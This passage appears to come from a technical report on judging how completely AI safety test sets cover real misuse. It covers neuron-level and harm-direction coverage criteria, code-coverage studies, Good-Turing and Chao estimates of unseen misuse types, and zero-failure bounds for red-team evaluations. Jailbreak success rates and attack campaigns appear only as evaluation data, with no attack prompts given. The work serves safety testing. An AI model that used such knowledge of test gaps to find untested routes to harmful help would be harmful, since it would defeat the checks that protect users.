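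Cody and colleagues also measured coverage against the training data. An evaluator could use the same method to look for request types missing from a model's safety training data, but developers seldom publish it.

### Neuron coverage and its history

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the best-known criterion based on a network's internals. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $a_n(x)$ the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, and $\tau$ the threshold, the neuron coverage of a test set $T$ is

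$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : a_n(x) > \tau \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

The paper compared neuron coverage with ordinary code coverage on ten randomly chosen inputs, and concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of how thorough the tests were. Together, the 10,000 test images in a standard collection of handwritten digits covered 58, 76 and 84 percent of the neurons in three small networks.

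*TensorFuzz* (2018) describes finer criteria that followed. K-multisection coverage records the range of each neuron's output during training, divides it into $k$ sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs beyond the ends of a normal range. The short history in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) includes another measure, surprise adequacy, which is based on how unusual a test is compared with the training data.

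Many of these criteria are impractical for language models because finding each neuron's normal range, across billions of neurons, would require running the training data through the model again. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), an early study of such criteria under jailbreak attacks, found five that could be adapted.

Plain neuron coverage has another weakness in large models. In a later experiment with three 7-billion-parameter models, ordinary sets of harmful requests already activated 99 percent or more of the neurons, so adding more requests could barely raise the score.

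### Directions associated with harm

That experiment comes from Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, who propose measuring coverage only on the parts of a model's internal state that relate to safety. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Earlier research found that particular directions in this space correspond to concepts, including harmful ones. The method works as follows:

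1. Choose a calibration set of 100 harmful requests, balanced across the categories of interest.
2. Run them through the model and record the hidden states from its middle layers.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, to extract 64 directions.
4. Measure how far each test request lies along each direction.
5. Compute coverage from these measurements.

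If $h(x)$ is the hidden state for request $x$, $\mu_0$ the average over the calibration set and $v_j$ the $j$-th direction, the measurement in step 4 is

$$f_j(x) = v_j^T\,(h(x) - \mu_0)$$

Wei and colleagues define six criteria. The first three treat each direction separately, and the others consider combinations.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Share of directions on which at least one request scores above a threshold |
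| Top-k feature coverage | Share of directions that are among the two strongest for at least one request |
| Feature intensity coverage | Share of intervals reached, after dividing the range of each direction into ten |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Share of 32 clusters, found in the calibration set, that contain at least one test request |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Share of pairs of directions that at least one request activates together |
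| Cluster boundary coverage | Share of clusters with at least one request assigned to them that lies far from the centre |

Pairwise concept coverage is 2-way combinatorial coverage with directions in place of professions and harms. With 64 directions there are 2,016 pairs.

The criteria follow three design principles. Paraphrases of existing requests should not raise coverage, harmless requests should not raise it either, and requests that produce harmful answers should raise it most. The last principle rewards difficulty, which is separate from coverage.

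Wei and colleagues tested the principles by adding different kinds of request to a set of harmful requests and measuring the change in coverage. They used three open models (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5) and two safety test sets, SORRY-Bench with 44 categories and OR-Bench-Toxic with ten. The table compares the average change in the six RACC criteria with that in the five neuron-level criteria.

| Added requests | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neuron-level, SORRY-Bench | RACC, OR-Bench | Neuron-level, OR-Bench |
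|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests from the same source | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Adding harmless requests raised the neuron-level scores the most. An evaluator who relied on those scores could make a safety test set look more complete by adding recipes and travel questions. Harmless requests barely raised the RACC score. RACC was less successful at discounting paraphrases, which on OR-Bench raised coverage by more than half as much as new harmful requests did.

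The third principle holds less reliably than Wei and colleagues state. They say that successful jailbreaks raised coverage more than ordinary harmful requests did, whatever the settings. But in their results for Vicuna at the default settings, the ordinary requests raised coverage more on five of the six criteria with both test sets.

RACC coverage also rises with the variety of requests in a test set. Wei and colleagues built sets of 100 requests from two, five or ten categories. Compared with the two-category sets, average coverage was 21 percent higher with five categories and 52 percent higher with ten, while the neuron-level average barely changed.

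Individual examples are less reassuring. For each criterion, Wei and colleagues show the request that raises coverage most when added to the set. For pairwise concept coverage, that request is a harmless question about how the assistant protects user data from hackers. It activates 276 pairs of directions, 14 percent of the total.

### Harms missing from the calibration set

RACC can measure only the harms that its calibration set represents. Wei and colleagues showed this by calibrating it on two categories at a time and then measuring its coverage of 100-request test sets, each drawn from two categories. Average coverage was 10 percent lower when the test set shared one category with the calibration set, and 25 percent lower when it shared neither.

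They rightly present this as evidence that RACC measures specific harms and not just anything unusual, but it is also a serious limitation for finding gaps. If an evaluator calibrates RACC on requests about hate, violence and theft, adding requests about falsified load tests may raise coverage very little, even though the test set has become broader. A score near 100 percent would mean that the set covers the directions found in 100 existing requests.

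The method also needs access to the model's hidden states, which developers have for their own models but customers usually don't. Wei and colleagues tested it only on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Scores from different models aren't directly comparable because each model has its own directions.

### Whether code coverage predicts the faults found

None of these criteria has a long record in safety testing, but software researchers have spent decades checking whether code coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests will find.

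They usually need a program with known faults, and the common way to get one is mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a reversed condition. A set of tests detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it. In the late-fee program, changing `>` to `>=` produces a mutant that neither test would detect, since bills at 10 and 45 days give the same totals either way. The undetected mutant shows that no test checks day 30, a gap that full statement and decision coverage did not reveal.

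Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used mutants to study five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. They drew random sets from each program's existing tests, 1,000 sets of each size, with sizes ranging from three tests to 3,000. They measured three kinds of coverage and the share of mutants detected for each of the 31,000 sets.

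Across test sets of all sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of mutants detected was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that the sets rank in the same order on both measures. But larger sets have higher coverage and detect more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of the same size, the correlation always fell, usually to a low or moderate level. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it dropped from about 0.85 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on set size.

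Stricter criteria did not help much. Statement coverage, decision coverage and a still stricter criterion were so closely correlated that they gave almost the same information. The strictest of the three is similar to one that US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but should not be a quality target.

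The main weakness of the study is how it counts faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the full set of tests missed behaved the same as the original program, and excluded it. This removed up to 35 percent of the mutants, some of which were probably real faults that the developers' tests could not find. Studies that use existing tests to define the possible failures tend to leave out the ones that are hardest to detect.

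By contrast, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) found that statement coverage was the best predictor of mutants detected, ahead of stricter criteria, in existing sets of tests from many open-source projects. It compared whole projects, while Inozemtseva and Holmes compared sets of tests for the same program. An evaluator choosing between two safety test sets for one model is closer to the situation Inozemtseva and Holmes studied.

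### Evidence against neuron coverage

The evidence for neuron coverage is weaker. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified algorithms that make adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes. To raise neuron coverage, they added a term that pushed the algorithms towards inputs that activate new neurons. They then compared the resulting test sets on how many defects they found, how natural the inputs looked, and how evenly the network's outputs were spread over the possible classes.

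Harel-Canada and colleagues found that, in most configurations, tests with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects, used less natural inputs and produced more biased outputs. They had expected higher coverage to improve the tests. The experiment used networks much simpler than language models, and it examined the effect of optimising for neuron coverage rather than only measuring it. But a developer under pressure to report a high score would also be optimising for it.

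*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier experiments that seemed to support neuron coverage probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, not because of the high coverage that accompanied the search. The comparison between ASTRAL and its baseline is open to the same objection, since ASTRAL's generator learned from requests that had already succeeded.

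Retraining experiments also give little support for coverage measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes work by Yan and colleagues, who used coverage to guide the creation of test cases and then retrained networks on them. The networks' quality did not improve in step with coverage, and the coverage-guided method was less effective than an ordinary adversarial attack.

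Researchers are still debating newer versions of neuron coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a criterion that tracks how activity is distributed within each layer.

### Using coverage to choose the next test

The strongest defence of coverage criteria comes from Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, who also co-authored the critical study of Java programs. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, they argue that comparing random test sets of equal size doesn't reflect how developers use coverage. Developers look for code that their tests miss and write tests for it, so the set grows because they are trying to raise coverage. Holding size constant therefore removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

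They also identify a statistical problem in studies that ask whether a set of tests detects one particular fault. The outcome is then yes or no, and the correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a continuous score cannot reach 1. If a share $p$ of the sets detects the fault and the score follows a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} z_{1-p}^2\right)$$

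where $z_{1-p}$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a share $1-p$ of the distribution below it. The maximum is about 0.8 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.58 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9. For one real fault, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could detect it. A random tenth of the tests would include at least one of the 23 about 91 percent of the time, so even a perfect measure could have a correlation of only 0.56 with detection. Researchers who read 0.56 as "moderate" would underrate it.

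Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of mutants detected rather than a single yes-or-no result, so this limit doesn't apply directly to their study. Their study is still open to the objection about fixing test suite size.

Chen and colleagues then ran a comparison that they consider fairer, using 231 real faults from Java programs. They picked tests in random order and kept each one only if it covered code that the earlier ones had missed. After each addition, they compared the set with a random set of the same size, and repeated the process 100 times for every fault. On average, the sets chosen by coverage were more likely to detect the fault than the random sets. The coverage-based sets also did at least as well as sets chosen to detect new mutants, until they had covered all the code that the available tests could reach.

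After that point, coverage gives no further guidance, and choosing tests with mutants worked better than continuing with coverage or choosing at random. Chen and colleagues also cut test sets that detected a fault down to the tests needed for full coverage. Many of the smaller sets no longer detected the fault, although their coverage was unchanged. These results support using coverage to decide what to test next, but not stopping when it reaches 100 percent.

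A safety evaluator uses coverage in the same way when writing requests to fill the gaps an audit finds. In principle, the evaluator could also use an equivalent of mutation testing, by training copies of a model to help with one narrow type of misuse each and then checking how many of the copies the test set exposes. This would measure detection directly, but only for types of misuse the evaluator has thought of.

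Wei and colleagues provide some evidence that coverage can guide selection in safety testing. They mixed useful harmful requests with an equal number, in total, of paraphrases and harmless requests, then added batches in order of how much each raised coverage. When they had selected half of a SORRY-Bench pool, about 70 percent of the selection was useful under the RACC average and 25 percent under the neuron-level average. Neuron-level coverage therefore did worse than random selection, which would give about 50 percent.

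In a second task, 70 percent of the candidates were failed attacks. The half of the pool selected using RACC contained about 110 successful attacks from 37 of the 44 categories, while the half selected using neuron-level coverage contained 89 from 33 categories. The calibration requests came from the same 44 categories, so the experiment shows only that RACC can help find varied examples of known harms.

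## Statistical estimates of misuse that has not been seen

Each of the coverage measures so far needs a list of occupations, hazards, combinations of features or known harmful requests. Ecologists have methods that estimate how much is missing without such a list. To use them, an evaluator needs a random sample of real misuse and a count of the request types that appear in it only once or twice.

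### From insects to software tests

Nobody can catch every insect in a rainforest, so any survey misses some species. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) from about half a hectare of forest, and found 6,144 species. To estimate how many species a survey missed, ecologists look at the rarest ones in the catch. If many species turned up only once, the survey probably missed many more, whereas it probably missed few if every species turned up dozens of times.

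*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on millions of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path the input takes through the code corresponds to the insect's species. In 12 hours on an image-processing library, the fuzzer generated 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, including 447 that occurred once and 70 that occurred twice. From these counts, Böhme estimated that the fuzzer had found 78 percent of the paths it could reach, so continuing was useful. After another 12 hours, the estimate was 98 percent.

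Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helped to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers used their own experience to decide.

Böhme also answers an older objection by Rushby. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, but software can behave quite differently on two similar inputs. Böhme replies that the ecologists' methods don't assume smoothness. They estimate how often new behaviour will turn up, without predicting what it will be.

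### Deriving the Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing devised the basic formula while breaking the Enigma code in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple justification for the formula, but Good forgot the details and had to publish a different one.

Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ misuse requests at random and sorts them into types. If $f_1$ types appear exactly once, then a share $f_1/n$ of the requests have a type that none of the other $n-1$ requests has. The next request will be compared with $n$ requests instead of $n-1$, which makes little difference, so $f_1/n$ also estimates the chance that its type is new.

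The algebra confirms this. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a request belongs to type $i$. The sample misses type $i$ if all $n$ requests belong to other types, which has probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The expected unseen mass $U$ is therefore

$$E[U] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

Type $i$ appears exactly once with probability $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, because any one of the $n$ requests could be the one that belongs to it. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives

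$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The two sums differ only in the exponent. On average, $f_1/n$ equals the unseen mass for a sample one request smaller. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, also uses this identity. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that the resulting bias is at most $1/n$. The derivation assumes that each request is drawn independently from an unchanging mix, but it assumes nothing about how many types exist or how common they are.

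Suppose experts sort a sample of 1,000 real misuse requests into 300 types, of which 120 appear once and 40 appear twice. The estimated unseen mass is 120/1,000, or 12 percent, so about one in eight future misuse requests would belong to a type the sample doesn't contain.

With $f_2$ for the number of types that appear twice, Chang and colleagues give the standard error as

$$\frac{\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{120 + 80}}{1{,}000} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

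The 95 percent interval is therefore about 9 to 15 percent, based on an approximation for large samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an older guarantee that holds for any mix of types, but for 1,000 requests it allows an error of 16 percentage points in either direction. The approximate intervals performed well in Chang and colleagues' simulations with equally common types, so the narrower interval is probably closer to the truth.

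### A lower bound on the number of types

The unseen mass doesn't reveal how many types are missing, because 12 percent of misuse could come from 50 unseen types or 5,000. The statistician Anne Chao showed that the same counts give a minimum. If $f_0$ is the number of types the sample misses, the expected counts are

$$E[f_0] = \sum_i (1-p_i)^n, \qquad E[f_1] = n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad E[f_2] = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-2}$$

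Each term in the middle sum is the square root of the matching terms in the outer two sums multiplied together. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then implies that the square of the middle sum cannot exceed the product of the outer two. Rearranging, and putting the observed counts in place of the expected ones, gives the estimated minimum:

$$f_0 \ge \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

For the invented sample this is $0.999 \times 120^2/80$, or about 180. The estimated total is therefore at least 480 types, of which the sample holds at most about 62 percent. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 410 to 590 for the 480 figure.

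The sample thus represents 88 percent of misuse by frequency but at most 62 percent of its types. The figures differ because the missing types are rare. If there are exactly 180 of them, each accounts for one request in 1,500 on average, and if there are more, the average is lower.

The minimum is close to the true number only when the rare types are about equally common. In a long tail they are not, so the true number is probably higher, perhaps much higher. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model the same question 15 times and sorted the answers into six meanings, three of which appeared once and two twice. They then assumed that 21 further meanings existed, each with a probability of 1 percent. Chao's formula gave just over two missing meanings, far below the assumed 21. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass was 20 percent,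 close to the assumed 21 percent. That close match was partly luck, since one more or one fewer single appearance would have moved the estimate by almost seven percentage points.

The estimated minimum can also be too high. In Böhme's first example, the estimated total was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours, but after a full week the fuzzer had found only 5,392 and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The bound holds on average and for a fixed mix of species, but this fuzzer changed its inputs based on which earlier ones had reached new paths.

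Böhme ran ten 100-hour fuzzing campaigns on each of six programs. The estimates stabilized quickly for most programs, but two had many rare paths, and the fuzzer kept finding new ones. For one of these two, a cryptography library, the estimated share of paths found fell from 93 to 89 percent between 48 and 100 hours, even though the number found rose. Böhme had no true totals and checked the estimates against the 100-hour figures instead, so the test mainly shows how quickly the estimates stabilize.

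The same counts can help an evaluator decide whether to pay experts to label more requests. If the sample grows by $m$ requests, the expected number of new types is

$$f_0\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{f_1}{n f_0 + f_1}\right)^m\right]$$

If $f_0$ is at its minimum of 180, another 1,000 requests would reveal about 88 new types and reduce the unseen mass to about 6 percent. Ecologists advise against forecasting beyond twice the original sample size.

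### Scoring a test set against a random sample

An evaluator can use the same sample to score a test set. The method has four steps:

1. Fix the test set and list the request types it contains.
2. Draw a random sample of real misuse requests.
3. Have experts decide whether each request belongs to one of the listed types.
4. Divide the number that do by the size of the sample.

If 640 of the 1,000 requests match, the estimated frequency-weighted coverage is 64 percent. Each request either matches or doesn't, so the Wilson formula applies, and the 95 percent interval is 61 to 67 percent.

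This method does not need a complete harm space. When a request of a type nobody has listed comes up, it counts as a miss, whereas an audit would overlook it.

An evaluator who uses the sample to improve the test set should draw a new sample to score the improved set. Suppose the evaluator adds the types of the 360 requests that didn't match. The set now matches the whole sample, but its coverage is not 100 percent. If it contains only the 300 types in the sample, the Good-Turing estimate puts its coverage at about 88 percent.

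A sample that is large enough overall can be too small for any one profession. If only 40 of the 1,000 requests concern accounting and ten of those match, coverage in accounting is 25 percent, with an interval of 14 to 40 percent. The interval doesn't include the uncertainty from matching errors. If experts wrongly count as matches a tenth of the requests whose type is missing from the test set, true coverage of 60 percent will be measured as 64 percent.

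Getting a random sample of misuse is the hardest part. If one conversation in 200 involves misuse, an evaluator has to review about 200,000 conversations to find 1,000 examples. A filter could select conversations for review, but general filters can miss nearly all specialist misuse, so high coverage of a filtered sample would not show that a test set covers misuse in the professions. Böhme similarly warns that statistical estimates in fuzzing cover only the faults that the checking tool can detect.

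### Why the formulas fail on an authored test set

The Good-Turing formula would give a meaningless result if applied to the test set instead of a real sample, because whoever writes the test set decides how many requests of each type to include.

If a test set has a quota of six requests per type, no type appears exactly once, so $f_1$ is zero and the formula gives an unseen mass of zero. Cutting the quota to one makes every type appear exactly once and raises the estimate to 100 percent, even though the set still contains the same types and has the same coverage. Removing near-duplicates causes a similar error because it turns types that appeared several times into types that appear once.

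Drawing requests at random from the finished set doesn't help, because the draws reflect the author's choices rather than what users send. The formula is valid for requests that a language model writes independently from one fixed instruction, but the result describes what that model tends to write. In the earlier example of a model that favours three of 20 ways to misuse a domain, the expected value of $f_1/n$ for a set of 50 requests is about 7 percent, which is roughly the chance that the model's next request will be of a new type. It doesn't measure how often real users ask for any of the 20, or for a type the model would never write about. Böhme's results have the same limit, because they apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

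### How the definition of a type changes the result

Even with a perfect random sample, the estimates depend on how finely the evaluator divides the requests into types. If experts sort the 1,000 requests into four professions, every type appears many times and the estimated unseen mass is zero. The estimate can rise to 100 percent if they treat every difference in method, victim and document as a new type, because all 1,000 requests may then be unique.

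*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows with real data that the estimated number of types depends on how similar two units of text must be to count as the same type. It groups units by the proportion of words they share. When two units had to share at least half of their combined vocabulary, nearly every unit was its own type and the number of types seemed unlimited. When they had to share only a quarter, the same data gave finite totals, such as about 191 types for one benchmark and 550 for another.

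An evaluator should define what counts as one type of misuse before counting types, and report results at more than one level of detail. The definition should also suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, two requests might count as the same type if a model that refuses one nearly always refuses the other, since a test of either is then a fair test of both. Checking this takes experiments, but refusal behavior is a better basis for grouping requests than shared vocabulary.

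Experts may still disagree about where a request belongs. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomists looked at pairs of bumblebee pictures and were right only 60 percent of the time about whether both showed the same species. Request types have no biological basis that could settle such disagreements, and the reviewers of the NodeSyn taxonomy disagreed most about its narrowest categories. These errors affect the estimates strongly because the formulas depend on counts of the rarest types. If experts mistakenly give each of 30 ordinary requests its own new type, $f_1$ rises from 120 to 150 and the estimated unseen mass rises from 12 to 15 percent.

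### When misuse changes or attackers adapt

The formulas also require independent draws. One user may send 30 versions of the same request, which makes a rare type look common and the unseen mass look smaller than it is. Sampling one request per user reduces the problem.

A sample also goes out of date. New tax rules or laboratory software can create new kinds of misuse within weeks, and an estimate from last year's conversations cannot account for them. Where the sample comes from matters too. Böhme compares rare program behaviour to species that live only in Madagascar, which a survey of the world's other rainforests would never find. Similarly, a sample from a public chatbot could miss misuse by accountants who work entirely through their employer's own system.

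Deliberate adversaries are harder to account for because they react to the defences. Suppose a test set covers 64 percent of misuse requests, and a developer trains a model to refuse every type in the set. If a quarter of the covered requests then shift to types outside the set, coverage falls to 48 percent, although the test set hasn't changed. The shift would probably favour types that the model still helps with, so the untested types would matter more while the test results improved.

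Böhme's fuzzer had a milder version of this problem because it built new inputs from earlier ones that had reached new code. Ten minutes into one run, the tests had covered 70.5 percent of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent because the fuzzer had found a way into a new part of the program. Böhme found that such errors shrink as a campaign continues and the fuzzer has less left to discover. There is less reason to expect errors in forecasts of misuse to shrink, because people can keep inventing new kinds of misuse and share the ones that work.

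### Blind-spot mass and types with too few examples

One example of a type is weak evidence about how a model handles it, so an evaluator may also want to know how much misuse belongs to types with only a few examples. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure for this. If type $i$ appears $N_i$ times in the data and $\tau$ is the minimum acceptable number of examples, the blind-spot mass is

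$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_{i:\,N_i < \tau} p_i$$

When $\tau = 1$, this is the unseen mass. A second version multiplies each term by a risk weight, much as severity-weighted coverage does.

Pal and colleagues tried the measure on data from wearable motion sensors and on 275 hospital admissions. They divided the sensor data into short windows and grouped these by activity, orientation and intensity of movement. They grouped the admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. With a minimum of five examples, the blind-spot mass was 94.9 percent for both datasets. They did not study language models or misuse.

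Pal and colleagues calculated their results with plug-in probabilities, taking each type's share of the sample as its true probability, although they describe the method as Good-Turing estimation. A type that the sample misses gets a probability of zero, so at $\tau = 1$ the calculation always gives a blind-spot mass of zero, however much the sample misses.

A true Good-Turing version is easy to write down. The estimated probability of all types that appear exactly $k$ times is $(k+1)f_{k+1}/n$, where $f_{k+1}$ is the number of types that appear $k+1$ times. Adding these up for every $k$ below $\tau$ gives

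$$\hat{B}_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau} j f_j$$

The Good-Turing estimate is the share of the sample in types that appear $\tau$ times or fewer, while the plug-in estimate counts only types that appear fewer than $\tau$ times. For the invented sample of 1,000 requests and a minimum of two examples, the Good-Turing estimate is 20 percent and the plug-in estimate is 12 percent.

The error hardly affects the hospital result. The 94.9 percent figure means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times. The other 14 admissions had codes that appeared at least five times each, so at most one code appeared exactly five times. The Good-Turing version would therefore give either 94.9 or 96.7 percent.

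A bigger weakness is that the 95 percent figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the data. When they split the 14 activities in a public sensor dataset into 44 and then 78 narrower states, the blind-spot mass rose. The matching figures for sensors and hospitals are therefore weak evidence of a general law, since a finer division would push either figure towards 100 percent. The public sensor windows also overlap by half, so they are not independent draws.

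The threshold is still useful for safety testing if the evaluator estimates the probabilities from a random sample of real misuse and counts the examples in the test set. Suppose that 250 of the 640 requests that matched the invented test set belong to types for which the set has at least five items. Coverage is then 64 percent if the evaluator requires one item per type and 25 percent if the evaluator requires five.

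### What zero failures can establish

Sample size also limits what an evaluator can conclude about the types a test set does contain. The calculation that allowed a failure rate of 45 percent after five refusals works for any number of independent tests. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score on $n$ tests:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

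The rule of three estimates an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests. If a model has no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or one failure in 174 prompts. With no failures on 2,100 prompts, the limit is one in 701.

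Kaur then asks how strongly a perfect score should change someone's mind. The calculation compares a riskier model, which fails at rate $p$, with a safer one, which fails at a fraction $r$ of that rate. A perfect score on $n$ prompts multiplies the odds that the model is the riskier one by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

To divide the odds by a chosen factor $k$, an evaluator needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln k}{p(1-r)}$$

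prompts. Kaur's two theorems follow from this formula once the evaluator sets a limit on how many prompts are affordable. If the harm is common enough, some affordable number of prompts will divide the odds by $k$. If it is rarer than a certain rate, no affordable set of independent prompts can do so, however varied they are. With a limit of 100,000 prompts and a safer model that fails half as often, halving the odds is impossible for harms rarer than about one in 72,000.

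| Prompts needed, all without a failure | $p$ = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To halve the odds that the model is the riskier one | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| To keep the riskier model's chance of a perfect score below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| To divide the odds by ten | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

Kaur compared these requirements with eight widely used test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. Seven are large enough to meet the 5 percent standard for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and none is large enough for 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models takes more prompts. If one model fails on 1 percent of prompts and another on 0.5 percent, the suites would have a 15 to 59 percent chance of detecting the difference. An 80 percent chance requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

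The analysis uses only the size of each suite and assumes the failure rates, so it does not rank the suites by quality. Two of the eight suites don't measure whether a model gives harmful help. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests used to test for unnecessary refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

Kaur calculates that, for a harm rate of 1 percent and 520 prompts, a perfect score carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But a single failure is also evidence for the safer model, because the riskier model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and the safer one between two and three times. Kaur notes later in the paper that which model a single failure favors depends on the harm rate. The rate must be between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent for a single failure to favor the riskier model and still carry less evidence than a perfect score.

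All these figures assume that the prompts are independent, but many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent prompts. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of roughly 2 percent instead of 0.57 percent. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the dependence for exact work.

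More importantly, a perfect score on authored prompts puts no limit on failures outside the tested types. If those types make up 64 percent of misuse and the 520 prompts are a fair sample of them, the upper limit on the unsafe rate over all misuse is

$$0.64 \times 0.0057 + 0.36 \times 1 \approx 0.364$$

or about 36 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the missing types, so adding more prompts of the same types would barely lower it.

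A random sample of real misuse gives a much better limit. If a model refused all 1,000 requests in the invented sample, the rule of three would put its unsafe rate at no more than about 0.3 percent over all misuse of that kind. This limit covers even the types that the sample missed, because they also had a chance to appear in it. This is a strong argument for replaying real conversations, although 0.3 percent of misuse could still include a rare type that does great damage.

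The rule of three also gives a tighter limit than the one Böhme proposed for fuzzing. When no crash has occurred so far, Böhme uses the Good-Turing estimate, $f_1/n$, as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. After 24 hours in the image-library example, 95 paths had occurred once, so the bound was $95/n$, while the rule of three gives $3/n$. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for measuring how much behaviour remains unexplored than for bounding the chance of failure.

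Some newer methods estimate rare failures with fewer samples, but their purpose is to estimate how often a model will fail on given requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the requests most likely to produce a harmful behaviour, and can predict its emergence over up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference, which takes about 5 percent as many samples as plain repetition. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use a similar correction for events as rare as one in a billion. These methods can reveal a small risk of failure on a request that the model usually refuses, but only if someone supplies that request.

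Kaur's limits are also less severe for a skilled search for failures than for a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe are divided by nine. That is about as much evidence as a perfect score on 4,400 prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. These success rates are invented, and measuring real ones requires models that the evaluator already knows to be unsafe or acceptable. A campaign counts as a single trial even if it contains a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last.

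## Experiments that search for failures a test set missed

Evaluators often have no random sample of real misuse, but they can still check a test set for gaps. They have people or models search for ways the AI model can do harm, then count how many of the failures found are missing from the test set.

One new failure is enough to prove that a gap exists. Kaur calculates that if a search has a false-alarm probability of $\varepsilon$, a harmful answer that the evaluator can reproduce multiplies by $1/\varepsilon$ the odds that the model is capable of that harm. With a false-alarm probability of 5 percent, the factor is 20. A search that finds nothing proves much less, because the searchers may have looked in the wrong places.

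OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then ran new automated searches with its latest attack models. Testing on the old jailbreaks shows whether past failures have returned, but only the new searches can find failures missing from that collection.

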